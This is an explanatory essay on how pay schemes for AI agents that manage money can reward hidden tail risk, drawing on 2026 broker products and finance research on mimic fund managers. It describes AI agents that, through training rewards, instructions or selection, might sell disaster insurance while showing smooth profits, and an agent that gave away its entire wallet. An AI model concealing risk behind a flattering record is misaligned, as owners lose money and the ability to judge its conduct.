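# Incentive design for AI agents that manage money, and the risk of hidden risk-taking

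## AI agents that manage money and what counts as their pay

An AI agent with financial authority is a program that can trade, pay, borrow or invest on someone's behalf without asking them to approve each action. Most agents available to ordinary customers in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to a brokerage account or a crypto wallet. The owner writes instructions in plain English, and the agent turns them into orders.

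Incentive design is a much older subject, the part of economics that studies how to pay someone who makes decisions for you when you can see the results but not what they did. It applies to money-managing agents because whoever sets one up also determines, deliberately or not, what the agent gets for good and bad results. An agent that gains from profits but doesn't bear the losses can do very well by earning a little almost every month while exposing the account to a rare, ruinous loss. Economists have studied this problem in human fund managers for decades. Whether it carries over to a language model, which has no personal expenses or retirement to save for, depends on what counts as the model's pay.

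### What the agents can do in 2026

In May 2026, the US brokerage app Robinhood began letting technically minded customers connect their own agents to its platform. At the end of September it offered ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The user could then ask the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, for example, or set up a "Loop", a standing instruction that runs every morning or all night. The agent trades from its own account, and the user can limit how much it trades at a time and choose whether to approve each trade beforehand.

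The sums are still small. Robinhood's chief executive told investors in October that customers held over $250 million in these accounts, according to the text of the call published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so agents managed about 0.06% of its assets. Activity looks much larger. Roberts reports more than 150,000 agentic accounts and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 per account per day, so I would guess that "transaction" is defined broadly.

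Other brokers made similar moves in the same months. Interactive Brokers announced in October that eligible clients could let a connected AI submit orders for stocks, options and funds from a separately funded part of their account, without approving each order. One of its sample instructions is to sell covered calls whenever a stock's options become unusually expensive. The seller of a covered call collects a fee upfront, gives up the stock's gains above an agreed price, and bears nearly all of the loss if the stock collapses. Public, a smaller US broker, opened its agents to all users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027*. The US chief of Moomoo, another trading platform, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of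 the year.

In crypto, agents make payments as well as trades. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, presents its product for agents as a trading and spending account. It also reports the chief executive's claim that over 90% of agents' on-chain payments in stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency) run on the company's network. The product started in June. It added US shares in September and derivatives in early November, according to BTC-ECHO's *Krypto handeln per Chat?*

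Some firms do not give AI agents financial authority. Coinbase's plug-in for ChatGPT prompts the user to confirm every order, according to BTC-ECHO. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* describes a November pilot that keeps the client involved in trades.

Institutions have been slower to let AI agents manage money. Large hedge funds are using more AI in research and operations but warn against relying on it too heavily, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Professional traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep traders employed for a while.

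*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) presents the most complete institutional design. Its 44 agents forecast returns for 18 asset classes, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, criticise one another's proposals and vote, all within limits set by a human-written policy statement. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim are founders of the firm that is building the system. They offer a single illustrative run from March 2026, which they avoid calling a backtest.

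Poesis, a new Californian fund manager, is closer to real clients. Its agents choose 80 to 100 large American stocks and decide when to buy and sell, while the founders' team sets limits and approves the trades, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story. A Robinhood customer who leaves confirmation off lets an agent trade a few hundred dollars without approval, which is more authority than Poesis gives its agents over a fund.

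### The vocabulary of pay

When an investor gives a manager $100,000 to manage, the investor is the *principal*, the party whose money is at stake. The manager, human or software, is the *agent*, the party that makes decisions on the principal's behalf. *Pay* means anything the agent receives because of its results, whether money or something else.

*Moral hazard* is the agent's temptation to act against the principal's interests because she sees its results but not its actions. If her statement shows a gain of $5,000, she can't tell from it whether the manager bought government bonds or used her money to insure houses against earthquakes.

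*Limited liability* means the agent's pay cannot fall below a floor, however large the loss. A manager who receives 20% of profits earns $1,000 when the account gains $5,000, and earns zero whether it loses $5,000 or $50,000. AI agents have such a floor almost by nature, since they own nothing to forfeit. Finder, a comparison site, reviewed the terms of five retail platforms, and the customer bears the losses on all of them.

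A *mean-preserving spread* makes an outcome more variable without changing its average. Suppose the manager can either earn $5,000 for certain or toss a coin that brings a gain of $25,000 or a loss of $15,000. Both options average $5,000.

Pay is *convex* when each extra dollar of results adds more to it as results improve, and convex pay rewards added variance. A fee of 20% of profits is convex because an extra dollar earns the manager nothing while the account is in loss and 20 cents once it is in profit. Suppose he can choose between a certain profit of $5,000 and a fair coin toss that gains $25,000 or loses $15,000, which also averages $5,000. The certain profit earns him $1,000, while the coin toss earns him $5,000 or nothing, an average of $2,500. A *risk-neutral* manager, who chooses by average outcome alone, tosses the coin, and the investor's average gain after the fee drops from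 $4,000 to $2,500.

*Concave* pay has a slope that falls as results improve, and it penalises variance. Suppose the manager keeps 20% of the first $5,000 of profit and nothing beyond that, so his pay has an upper limit, or *cap*, of $1,000. He also covers 20% of any loss with his own money. The safe choice still pays him $1,000. The coin flip now either earns him $1,000 or costs him $3,000, an average loss of $1,000, so he declines it.

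A *long-shot bet* has a small chance of a very large gain and a likely small loss. *Tail selling* earns small, steady gains in exchange for bearing the risk of a rare large loss, as an insurer does. If the manager collects $5,000 in each of nineteen years out of twenty and loses the whole $100,000 in the other, the investor loses an average of $250 a year, but almost every annual statement looks excellent. The risk of the large loss, which those statements leave out, is a *hidden tail risk*.

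### Five ways for results to reach an AI agent

The economics above assumes someone who values money. A language model does not spend money, so it matters exactly how profits and losses affect its behavior.

Training is the most literal case. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists reinforcement learning among the ways trading agents adapt. FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, warns in its 2026 oversight report that badly designed reward functions could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets. Strictly speaking, the reward steers the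 training algorithm rather than motivating the agent, and once training stops, the policy receives no reward for good trades. Its habits were set during training by whoever wrote the scoring rule, and a customer who picks a model from a menu had no say in them.

An owner can also write a bonus or a target into the agent's instructions. The bonus need not exist, because the instruction works only to the extent that the text changes what the model does. Such instructions convey the owner's motives to the agent. Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, built a trading agent on Claude and told a Bloomberg reporter that it kept drifting toward large, dull companies (*AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, Los Angeles Times). He repeatedly overrode the model's default caution until the agent took the risks he liked. Trading simulated money, it then returned about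 7% in 30 days, against 4.5% for the S&P 500, with falls of as much as 22% along the way.

The budget is another possible incentive, because the run ends when the money is gone. Nesler once gave his agent about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. The agent won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost everything. Coinbase now offers an auto-stop that halts an agent earlier, once the portfolio has fallen by a percentage that the user chooses. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* explains that the limit sits on Coinbase's servers, where the agent cannot change it. The threat of being stopped motivates an agent only if its training or instructions lead it to give weight to staying in operation. Otherwise the budget only limits the owner's loss. That limit may well encourage the owner to let the agent gamble with $30 in ways he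 would never allow with his savings.

Selection doesn't require any agent to have a motive. In the design of Ang and colleagues, a "meta agent" compares past forecasts with the returns that followed and rewrites the other agents' code and prompts, and a review can remove portfolio methods that do badly. After enough rounds of this, the surviving agents are those whose records looked good, whatever produced those records. Retail traders select agents this way too, but less carefully, when they copy one another's bots. The Los Angeles Times piece mentions a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a 5,860% return in two days, which turned out to be impossible. Selection acts on a population, and people steer it by deciding what counts as a good record and how many years of it they want to see.

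Only the fee goes to people. Poesis plans to charge 1% of assets and 20% of profits. On a $100 million fund, that is $1 million a year whatever the results, plus $2 million if the fund gains $10 million, with no deduction if it loses $10 million. This is ordinary convex pay, and it motivates the firm, which chooses the models, writes the instructions and sets the limits. The founders have had their own money in the fund since August, which gives them a reason to avoid losses. Exchanges earn from trading volume, according to the Los Angeles Times piece, and bots trade often, so an exchange can profit from an agent that is losing its owner's money.

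### Hidden risk-taking and plain error

The best-known loss by an AI agent with a wallet had little to do with pay or incentives. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and an account on X. Strangers created a token in its name and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged in its replies.

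Pash, writing as pashpashpash, tells the rest of the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool name longer than 200 characters crashed the agent's session, and he had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed its habit of giving, but it did not recover the fact that it already owned a large stock of tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly that much in tokens. It then checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them all to the stranger.

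Pash puts the loss at roughly $450,000, and Finder puts it at about a quarter of a million. According to Infobae, the token was so thinly traded that the recipient got only tens of thousands of euros for it. ChainCatcher relays a rival explanation, a decimal error of three places that turned 52,439 tokens into 52,439,283. I find Pash's version more likely, because a decimal error would have had to match the wallet's entire balance by chance.

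On either account, the transfer was an error. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry, treats it as a malfunction, which seems right. An agent that takes hidden risks is rewarded until the bad event happens, but giving away the whole wallet could not have looked like a good result at any point. HODL FM reports that the agent had a public goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million, though Pash's own post does not mention one. If it did have that goal, the transfer worked directly against it. A transfer limit would have helped where a different bonus would not, and Infobae notes that there was no limit.

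The harder case is an agent that sells insurance against a crash and reports a profit every month, not by mistake but because its training, its instructions or its owner's fee rewards exactly that. The obvious remedy, making large profits worth less to the agent, seems to work against long-shot bets, since a manager who can never earn more than $1,000 has little use for a tiny chance of a fortune. It seems less effective against selling crash insurance, because a manager who makes a steady $5,000 profit that way already earns the full $1,000 in nineteen years out of twenty.

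## How hidden losses pass for skill

A manager can sell crash insurance by selling put options on a share index. A *put option* pays its buyer if the index ends below an agreed level, the strike price, on an agreed date. The seller collects a fee upfront. In most months the index stays above the strike, so the option expires worthless and the seller keeps the fee. In a crash, the seller owes many times the fee.

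### A fund with an enviable record

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated how it would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund starts with $10 million and sells put options on the S&P 500, with strike prices about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry.

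In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March, and collected a little over $1 million. By mid-January the index had risen to 419 and the same puts cost a quarter as much, so the fund reported a profit of $805,000, or 8.1% in its first month. If the index had instead fallen by a fifth by March, the fund would have owed more than its entire capital. Such a fall was plausible, since the index had dropped 20% on a single day in October 1987.

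Nothing of the kind happened in the eight years that Lo covers. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, $100 million invested in the fund would have grown to $2.7 billion, compared with $367 million in the S&P 500. The fund lost money in six of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. In the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, but it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have concluded that the manager had passed a severe test, though the S&P 500 fell by only 8.9% in the worst of those months.

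Standard risk statistics don't help much in detecting hidden losses. The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average return above the safe rate by how much its returns vary. Lo's fund has a ratio of 1.94, against 0.98 for the index, because a loss that hasn't happened yet adds nothing to the measured variation. Value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period, is limited by a shortage of data. Lo calculates that if an event has a true probability of 5% a year, an investor would need 475 years of returns to estimate that probability to within two percentage points.

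A list of the fund's holdings might not reveal the hidden risk either. Another of Lo's hypothetical funds trades 500 securities, and it buys one of them as the price falls and sells it as the price rises. When the share drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increases its holding from 5,850 to 33,013 shares. Together with the borrowing that pays for them, these trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a two-year put with a strike of $25, though they look like bargain hunting. An AI agent forbidden to trade options could build the same exposure with ordinary shares and borrowed money.

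### Copying any record

The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young went beyond Lo's example and showed that tail selling can imitate any record of beating a benchmark, meaning what investors could have earned without the manager, for instance from government bonds. *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007, working paper revised September 2008) describes the fund's performance by an excess return factor, x. If x is 1.10, the fund ends the year 10% ahead of the benchmark. Foster and Young call a manager unskilled if no strategy available to him beats the benchmark on average.

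The theorem is that an unskilled manager can deliver any return multiple x of 1 or more with a probability of at least 1/x, and otherwise loses the whole fund.

The proof is a recipe. Take a fund of $100 million, all of it in bonds, and a manager who wants to end the year 10% ahead:

1. He picks a put of the simplest kind, which pays exactly $1 if the index ends below the strike and nothing otherwise. He sets the strike so that the market price of this put is 1 − 1/1.10 dollars, or about 9.1 cents.
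2. He sells 110 million of these puts, collects $10 million and adds it to the fund. The fund now holds $110 million, which is exactly what he would owe if the index fell below the strike, so the buyers run no risk that he can't pay.
3. If the index stays above the strike, he owes nothing and is 10% ahead. If it falls below, the buyers take all $110 million.
4. The chance of the bad outcome is at most 9.1%. Shares earn more than bonds on average, so the index falls below the strike less often than the option's price implies. He therefore survives with a probability of at least 90.9%, which is 1/1.10.

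For any other target, he looks for a put that costs 1 − 1/x dollars. If the benchmark is a share index, he sells options that pay in shares instead of dollars, and the same argument applies. He can do all of this in a single day and then leave the money in the benchmark until the end of the year.

On average he has added nothing, since a 90.9% chance of $110 million has an expected value of $100 million. But multiplying the yearly chances gives him a probability of at least 1/1.10¹⁰, or about 39%, of beating the benchmark by 10% in every one of ten years. Out of a hundred such managers, about 39 would finish the decade with the same record as someone who really can earn 10% more than bonds every year.

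The mimic doesn't need to know what the skilled manager is doing, because he copies only the results. Foster and Young adapted the idea from "strategy stealing" in game theory, where one player copies another's moves. The proof assumes that the index moves without sudden jumps, that options trade at the prices the standard formula gives, and that the mimic can find buyers for as many options as he wants to sell. A very large fund might not find enough buyers. Foster and Young also note that longer-dated options would give the mimic better odds than the theorem guarantees.

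### What the mimic earns

As long as he avoids ruin, the mimic collects the same fees as the skilled manager. The chance of ruin cuts both his expected fees and the expected returns he delivers by the same factor, x. Foster and Young conclude that, under any contract without penalties, he earns at least as much in fees per dollar of expected return as the manager he imitates.

Foster and Young work through an example with a "two and twenty" contract, which pays the manager 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of profits above the benchmark. A $100 million fund invests in bonds that yield 5%, and the manager adds a real or fake 10% on top, for a total return of 15.5% a year. The annual fee is about 4.4% of the fund. They estimate that over ten years the mimic's expected fees are somewhat more than $40 million and the skilled manager's are more than $80 million. They take the 4.4% from the fund's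 value at the end of each year, although their own formula applies it to the value at the start. Correcting this changes the totals to about $42 million and $74 million.

The mimic's investors earn an average of about 1% a year after fees, when they could have earned 5% from the bonds. New investors will still join them, because until the crash his record attracts exactly as much money as the skilled manager's.

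Foster and Young argue that even a manager who fears ruin could use such a strategy by opening several funds under ostensibly separate management, each taking its own independent gamble. Some would fail, but he would still collect something close to the average.

### Repairs to the contract

Many hedge funds use a *high-water mark*, a rule that pays the manager a bonus only when the fund exceeds its highest past value. This stops him from earning a second bonus for winning back what he lost. It doesn't stop a mimic from collecting bonuses, because his fund reaches a new high every year until the year it loses everything. The rule also protects investors in ordinary losing funds less than it seems to. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) found that after poor results investors tend to withdraw and managers tend to close their funds, so investors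 often lose the credit for past losses against future fees.

Another idea is to delay the manager's bonus, and Foster and Young consider a contract that withholds the entire 20% for ten years. The mimic's fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving that long. If it does, it will have grown to $352 million and will owe him $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this sum the expected bonus, but he receives it only if the fund survives. Adjusted for the chance that it fails, the bonus is worth about $16.7 million to him, on top of the management fees he collects every year, even though he contributes nothing.

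Banks typically defer bonuses for three to five years, which makes even less difference. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, imagine a trader called McCoy who runs $500 million. He beats the S&P 500 by 5% a year through a gamble with a 5% annual chance of ruin, and he earns a fifth of the excess, or about $5 million a year. If the bank pays him annually, he collects 5% of the fund over five good years. If it pays him once at the end, he collects 5.6% because his excess returns have compounded, but he has only a 77% chance of lasting all five years. Weighted by his chance of still being in business on each payday, both pay schedules are worth about 4.3% of the fund.

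A longer delay widens the gap between the mimic's expected bonus and the skilled manager's. In Foster and Young's example, the mimic's is 39% of the skilled manager's after ten years and would be 15% after twenty. But his expected bonus never falls below zero, so he loses nothing by trying.

A *clawback* requires the manager to return past bonuses if later losses show that he didn't deserve them. Even if the investor could recover every dollar, a clawback would only have the same effect on the mimic as deferring his bonus. He keeps the money if the crash never comes and ends up with nothing if it does. The 2008 draft mentions clawbacks only in passing, as an unusual feature of contracts. The version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), adds them to the list of remedies that leave substantial room for gaming.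 According to a summary of the article on the blog Physics of Finance (2011), a delay of a few years may still deter some people, since the strategy could fail before they are paid.

Some investment banks proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young show that this can strengthen the incentive to take risks. When trouble is more likely, investors demand enough extra interest on such a bond to exactly offset the added risk. A bond with a 5% annual chance of becoming worthless must pay about 5.3% above the safe rate, and one with a 10% chance must pay about 11.1%. If managers receive a tenth of the excess return in these bonds, doubling the risk slightly more than doubles the value of their bonus.

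Requiring the manager to invest alongside his clients deters hidden risk-taking only if he is risk-averse. Suppose he must put up $10 million of a $100 million fund. He may be able to cancel his share of the risk with private trades, but Foster and Young find that the rule can fail even without them. Measured against bonds, his $10 million has a 39% chance of becoming $25.9 million and a 61% chance of becoming nothing, which averages out at $10 million. That is a fair bet with his own money, and he still collects fees on everyone else's. The money that the founders of Poesis keep in their own AI-run fund is therefore reassuring only to the extent that they are risk-averse.

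Foster and Young regard penalties as the best of the remedies in theory. The manager hands over a deposit at the start and forfeits it if the fund fails. A contract might pay 20% of ten years' excess profit, which is about $31.9 million if we ignore the management fee and the interest on bonds. The mimic has a 39% chance of winning that and a 61% chance of losing his deposit, so a $20 million deposit removes his expected profit. It also removes the skilled manager's reason to sign, because he could gain the same $31.9 million without clients by investing the $20 million himself at the same 10% above bonds. Both managers break even at the same deposit, whatever the target return, so any deposit large enough to keep out risk-neutral mimics also keeps out skilled managers.

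That result seems more fragile than the others because it requires the skilled manager to have $20 million and be able to earn his full excess return on it. An AI agent has no savings to invest elsewhere, so whoever posts the deposit for it must make the calculation.

One could also pay someone to prevent the disaster, but this is expensive because a year without a collapse is almost as likely under a careless manager as under a careful one. Noe and Young describe a bank worth £1 billion with a 1% chance of a collapse that a diligent risk manager would avert. Diligence takes effort he values at £10,000, and the bank can't observe it. If the bank pays him a bonus whenever it doesn't collapse, a lazy risk manager still collects 99% of the time. Diligence raises his expected pay by only 1% of the bonus, so the bonus has to be £1 million to make the effort worthwhile, and the bank pays it every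 time. A laboratory that wants a scientist to pursue a 1% chance of a £1 billion invention must offer the same prize, but it pays only when she succeeds, at an average cost of £10,000. With a typical degree of risk aversion, the risk manager's bonus falls to about £330,000, still 33 times the value he puts on his effort.

### How long a record would have to be

Contracts can't sort talented managers from mimics, and doing so by watching their returns can take decades. Noe and Young consider an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or a mimic, and who then sees him beat the market by 8% every year. She needs about 38 years of these returns to be 95% sure he is talented, even assuming that a talented manager never has a bad year.

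A mimic has about a 1/x chance of producing a record x times better than the benchmark, so such a record multiplies the odds that a manager is talented by x. An investor who starts at even odds needs to see a record 19 times better than the benchmark to be 95% sure of talent. The record of Lo's put-selling fund was about 7.4 times better than the S&P 500's, so the same investor would have been 88% sure that its manager was talented when the manager had no such talent.

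AI agents have much shorter records. Jake Nesler's agent beat the S&P 500 over 30 days with simulated money, which should raise an open-minded investor's confidence in its skill only from 50% to 50.6%.

Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion in the published paper than in their draft. In 2008 they called it extremely difficult to design fees that separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, unless investors know something about the strategies. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) rules out every mechanism that relies on past returns alone, and concludes that deferral and clawbacks need transparency about positions and strategies to work. Noe and Young later summarised the result by writing that the only effective schemes inflict severe personal penalties for bad performance. That agrees with the draft about deterring mimics, but omits its finding that such penalties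 also drive away skilled managers.

The draft ends with a warning that mimics could flood the market, since mimicry is cheap and pays well. This could push down average returns and make blow-ups more common. Investors who can't tell good managers from bad might then abandon both. Foster and Young advise skilled managers to reveal more about their strategies and risks, since a good record won't distinguish them from mimics.

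### Why big losses don't hurt the agent

A simpler model shows what the size of the hidden loss does to the manager's pay. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, consider a manager who receives a share of every gain, bears no losses and keeps his job until the first bad period. If each period is good with probability F, he can expect F/(1 − F) good periods before a bad one. His expected total pay is therefore

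share of gains × average gain in a good period × F/(1 − F).

This formula doesn't include the size of the loss. Suppose a manager earns 20% of profits and can run a $100,000 account in one of two ways. The first gains $5,000 in three years out of four and loses $5,000 in the other, for an average profit of $2,500 a year. He can expect three good years before the first loss, and $3,000 in bonuses. The second is the earlier example of tail selling, which gains $5,000 in nineteen years out of twenty but loses $250 a year on average. He can expect nineteen good years before the first loss, and $19,000 in bonuses.

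Success also attracts money, which magnifies the effect. Taleb and Sandis calculate a multiplier for the manager's expected pay over what works out as twenty periods. If the sum he manages grows by about 35% after each success, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 11 when the chance of a good period is 60%, and from 5.5 to 446 when it is 90%. A manager who rarely fails gains far more from this growth, and he is managing much more money when he does fail.

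Distributions like these are called *negatively skewed*, meaning that most outcomes are a little better than average and a few are far worse. This makes the average hard to estimate. Taleb and Sandis find that in one extreme but well-known type, more than 90% of observations are better than the true average, so a short record will usually look too good. They mention selling covered calls, the trade in Interactive Brokers' sample instruction, as a way for fund managers to win more often while possibly earning less on average.

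Even an honest manager can hide losses this way. Taleb and Sandis include risks that people hide without meaning to. Foster and Young compare a con artist with a trader who has had a lucky run and sincerely believes he can outsmart the market, and they find that investors fare about the same with either. They also cite evidence that many equity hedge funds have returns resembling those of a put seller, but caution that this doesn't prove the managers are doing it on purpose. So an AI agent could pose this risk whether or not it can intend to deceive anyone. If its owner keeps it because its returns look good, it may be selling tails even though nobody mentioned them in its training or instructions.

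Taleb and Sandis propose that anyone who can harm others by taking risks should bear some of the damage. They call this necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Foster and Young's result on equity stakes supports that caution, since a risk-neutral manager will take a fair gamble even with his own money. Taleb and Sandis also expect the rule to remove reckless managers over time, because those who bear their own losses eventually go broke.

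### Paying on a moving date

Makarov and Plantin (2015) reach a more hopeful result in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, partly because they look for a contract that stops a manager who may be skilled from gambling when she runs out of good ideas, while Foster and Young want one that keeps unskilled managers out.

In their model, investors judge a manager's skill from her returns and move their money accordingly. She can secretly add any gamble that neither gains nor loses on average. Under short contracts, she is more tempted to gamble when skill shows up clearly in returns, because good results then do more for her reputation. She is also more tempted when she could use a lot of new money profitably, and when she is impatient, since she can fool investors only for a while. Managers who started very well and then disappointed are especially prone to it. In a simplified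 version where she can choose any pattern of gains and losses, she sells disaster insurance and adds some noise so that investors can't recognise the trade.

A high-water mark does not lead a fund manager to gamble as long as investors leave their money in place, but it generally stops working once they chase performance. Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract that defers her pay to dates that shift with her cumulative performance. The promised amount also changes, but it is always at least what she could earn elsewhere, so she has no reason to renegotiate. In their model, this contract completely removes the incentive to gamble.

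This is consistent with Foster and Young. A mimic's chance of survival shrinks every year, so a long enough record eventually distinguishes skill from luck, and Makarov and Plantin's contract relies on this. It can take decades, judging by Noe and Young's figure of 38 years. For the contract to work, the manager must also care about money she will receive much later, and both sides must be able to hold each other to the agreement until then.

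Those conditions are hard to meet with an AI agent. A Robinhood customer can switch to another model next month. If the agent is taking a risk that causes a loss once in twenty years, the customer will probably have replaced it long before the loss occurs, while its record is still good.

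## How the shape of pay changes risk-taking

If you plot a manager's pay against the final value of the account, the bends in the line show which gambles he will want to take. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies which line is best for an investor who must give the manager a reason to work when he can also gamble in secret. Unlike Foster and Young's mimic, this manager adds real value if he makes an effort.

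### A manager who can gamble for free

The model runs in five steps:

1. The investor offers a contract s(y), which sets the manager's pay for every possible final result y. His pay can't fall below a floor.
2. The manager decides how hard to work. Effort costs him something, and she can't see it.
3. He privately learns an intermediate result x, which is higher on average if he worked harder.
4. He can then add any gamble that neither gains nor loses on average, at no cost to himself. In other words, he can turn x into any mean-preserving spread of x.
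5. The gamble produces the final result y, and the investor pays him s(y).

The intermediate result might be a trader's profit in December, just before the bank sets his bonus. *Optimal Contracts with Hidden Risk* (Li and Williams, 2022) describes Matthew Taylor, a Goldman Sachs trader who by December 2007 had lost most of his profits for the year and expected a much smaller bonus. He placed an $8.3 billion bet on S&P 500 futures and made false entries to conceal it. Goldman lost $118.4 million closing the position.

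To see why a manager would do this, take the earlier fee of 20% of profits on a $100,000 account, and suppose the account can end anywhere between zero and $200,000. The manager is on course for $105,000, which would earn him $1,000. He could instead turn the $105,000 into a 52.5% chance of $200,000 and a 47.5% chance of nothing. He would earn $20,000 if the account reached $200,000, so his average fee would rise to $10,500. The investor's average share would fall from $104,000 to $94,500, and almost half the time she would be left with nothing.

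The most that a risk-neutral manager can earn on average by gambling from x is the *concave closure* of the pay schedule:

sᶜ(x) = the highest value of (1 − p) · s(w) + p · s(z), over all w, z and p for which (1 − p) · w + p · z = x.

Here w and z are two possible final results, and p is the chance of ending at z. On a graph, the closure looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the pay schedule. The gap between the string and the schedule is what the manager gains by gambling. There is a gap where pay is convex, but none anywhere if pay is concave throughout.

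Under the 20% profit share, the manager gambles until the account either reaches $200,000, which pays him $20,000, or falls to zero, which pays him nothing. On average, the investor pays him the same as she would for a 10% share of the account's final value, but she also bears the risk of his gambling. She doesn't get more effort in return. The contract nominally gives him 20 cents for every extra dollar of profit, but since he is going to gamble anyway, an extra dollar only improves his odds of reaching $200,000, and that improvement is worth 10 cents to him.

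A bonus for reaching a target encourages a different gamble. Suppose the investor pays the manager $1,000 if the account reaches $105,000, and nothing otherwise. A manager with $100,000 can take a bet with a 95.2% chance of bringing the account to exactly $105,000 and a 4.8% chance of losing everything. His average bonus from this bet is $952. This is tail selling, the same gamble that Foster and Young's mimic uses to beat his benchmark by 5%.

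### The no-gaming constraint

An investor who offers a bent schedule could offer its concave closure instead. The manager would expect the same pay at every x, so he would work just as hard and have no reason to gamble. Barron and colleagues prove that this switch never makes the investor worse off, and that it makes her better off if she or the manager dislikes risk. She can therefore limit her search to contracts under which the manager's utility, meaning the value he places on his pay, is concave in the final result. Barron and colleagues call this requirement the *no-gaming constraint*.

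The manager's ability to gamble hurts the person who hires him, because she would like to offer very convex pay. The best results are the strongest evidence of effort, so if he couldn't gamble and both of them were risk-neutral, she would pay him only for a narrow band of results at the very top, which a lazy manager would rarely reach. She can't use that contract when he can gamble. If he is risk-neutral and has limited liability, her best remaining option is pay that rises in a straight line with results.

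The proof compares any strictly concave contract with a linear one that pays the same for the worst possible result and leaves the manager equally well off overall. The linear contract pays less for poor results and more for good ones. The manager works harder as a result, because effort makes good results more likely. This pattern of pay also suits a risk-averse investor, because she pays less when she has done badly.

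Linear pay removes the manager's own reason to gamble, but it doesn't make him careful. He is indifferent to any fair gamble, so he will take whichever ones the investor prefers. Barron and colleagues show that a linear contract remains optimal even when the investor wants more risk, as a bank's shareholders might if they expect a bailout. The manager's indifference is also easily lost. If good results bring him new clients, for example, his total pay curves upwards again even though his fee is linear. A slightly concave fee would give the investor some margin against this, but the manager would put in a little less effort.

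This argument depends heavily on the assumption that gambles are fair. Index puts usually cost more than they pay out on average, so a risk-neutral agent with straight-line pay would sell as many as it could, whatever the risk of ruin. An investor who can't afford the losses in a crash would need to give the agent pay that bends downwards, or limit the position.

### What a straight line costs

Pay is linear only if it keeps falling as results worsen, down to the worst possible result. If it stops falling earlier, the pay schedule bends there, and the manager can gain by taking gambles that could land on either side of the bend. The manager must therefore still earn something after a moderate loss, so that a larger loss would reduce his pay further.

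A fee of 1% of the account's final value meets this condition, as long as the account can't fall below zero. The table compares this fee with two alternatives for an account that starts at $100,000.

| Final value | 20% of profits | 1% of final value | 20% of final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $500 | $10,000 |
| $95,000 | $0 | $950 | $19,000 |
| $105,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 | $21,000 |
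| $125,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $25,000 |

With the 1% fee, a certain profit of $5,000 pays the manager $1,050. The coin toss described earlier pays him $1,250 or $850, which also averages $1,050. The earlier tail-selling strategy, which is ruinous one year in twenty, pays him $997.50 a year on average, slightly less than the $1,000 he would get for leaving the money alone. With a 20% profit share, the same strategy would pay him $950 a year on average, while leaving the money alone would pay him nothing.

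But the 1% fee gives him little reason to work. An extra $1,000 of profit earns him $10, whereas a 20% profit share would earn him $200. To restore that incentive while keeping his pay linear, the investor would have to pay him 20% of the final value. He would then collect $19,000 in a year when he lost her $5,000, which no sensible investor would accept.

If the manager has $20,000 of his own to put at risk, the investor can subtract that amount from his pay at every level of profit or loss. He then receives 20% of any profit and covers 20% of any loss, so his pay still follows a straight line, even for the largest losses. For an AI agent, somebody else would have to put up the money.

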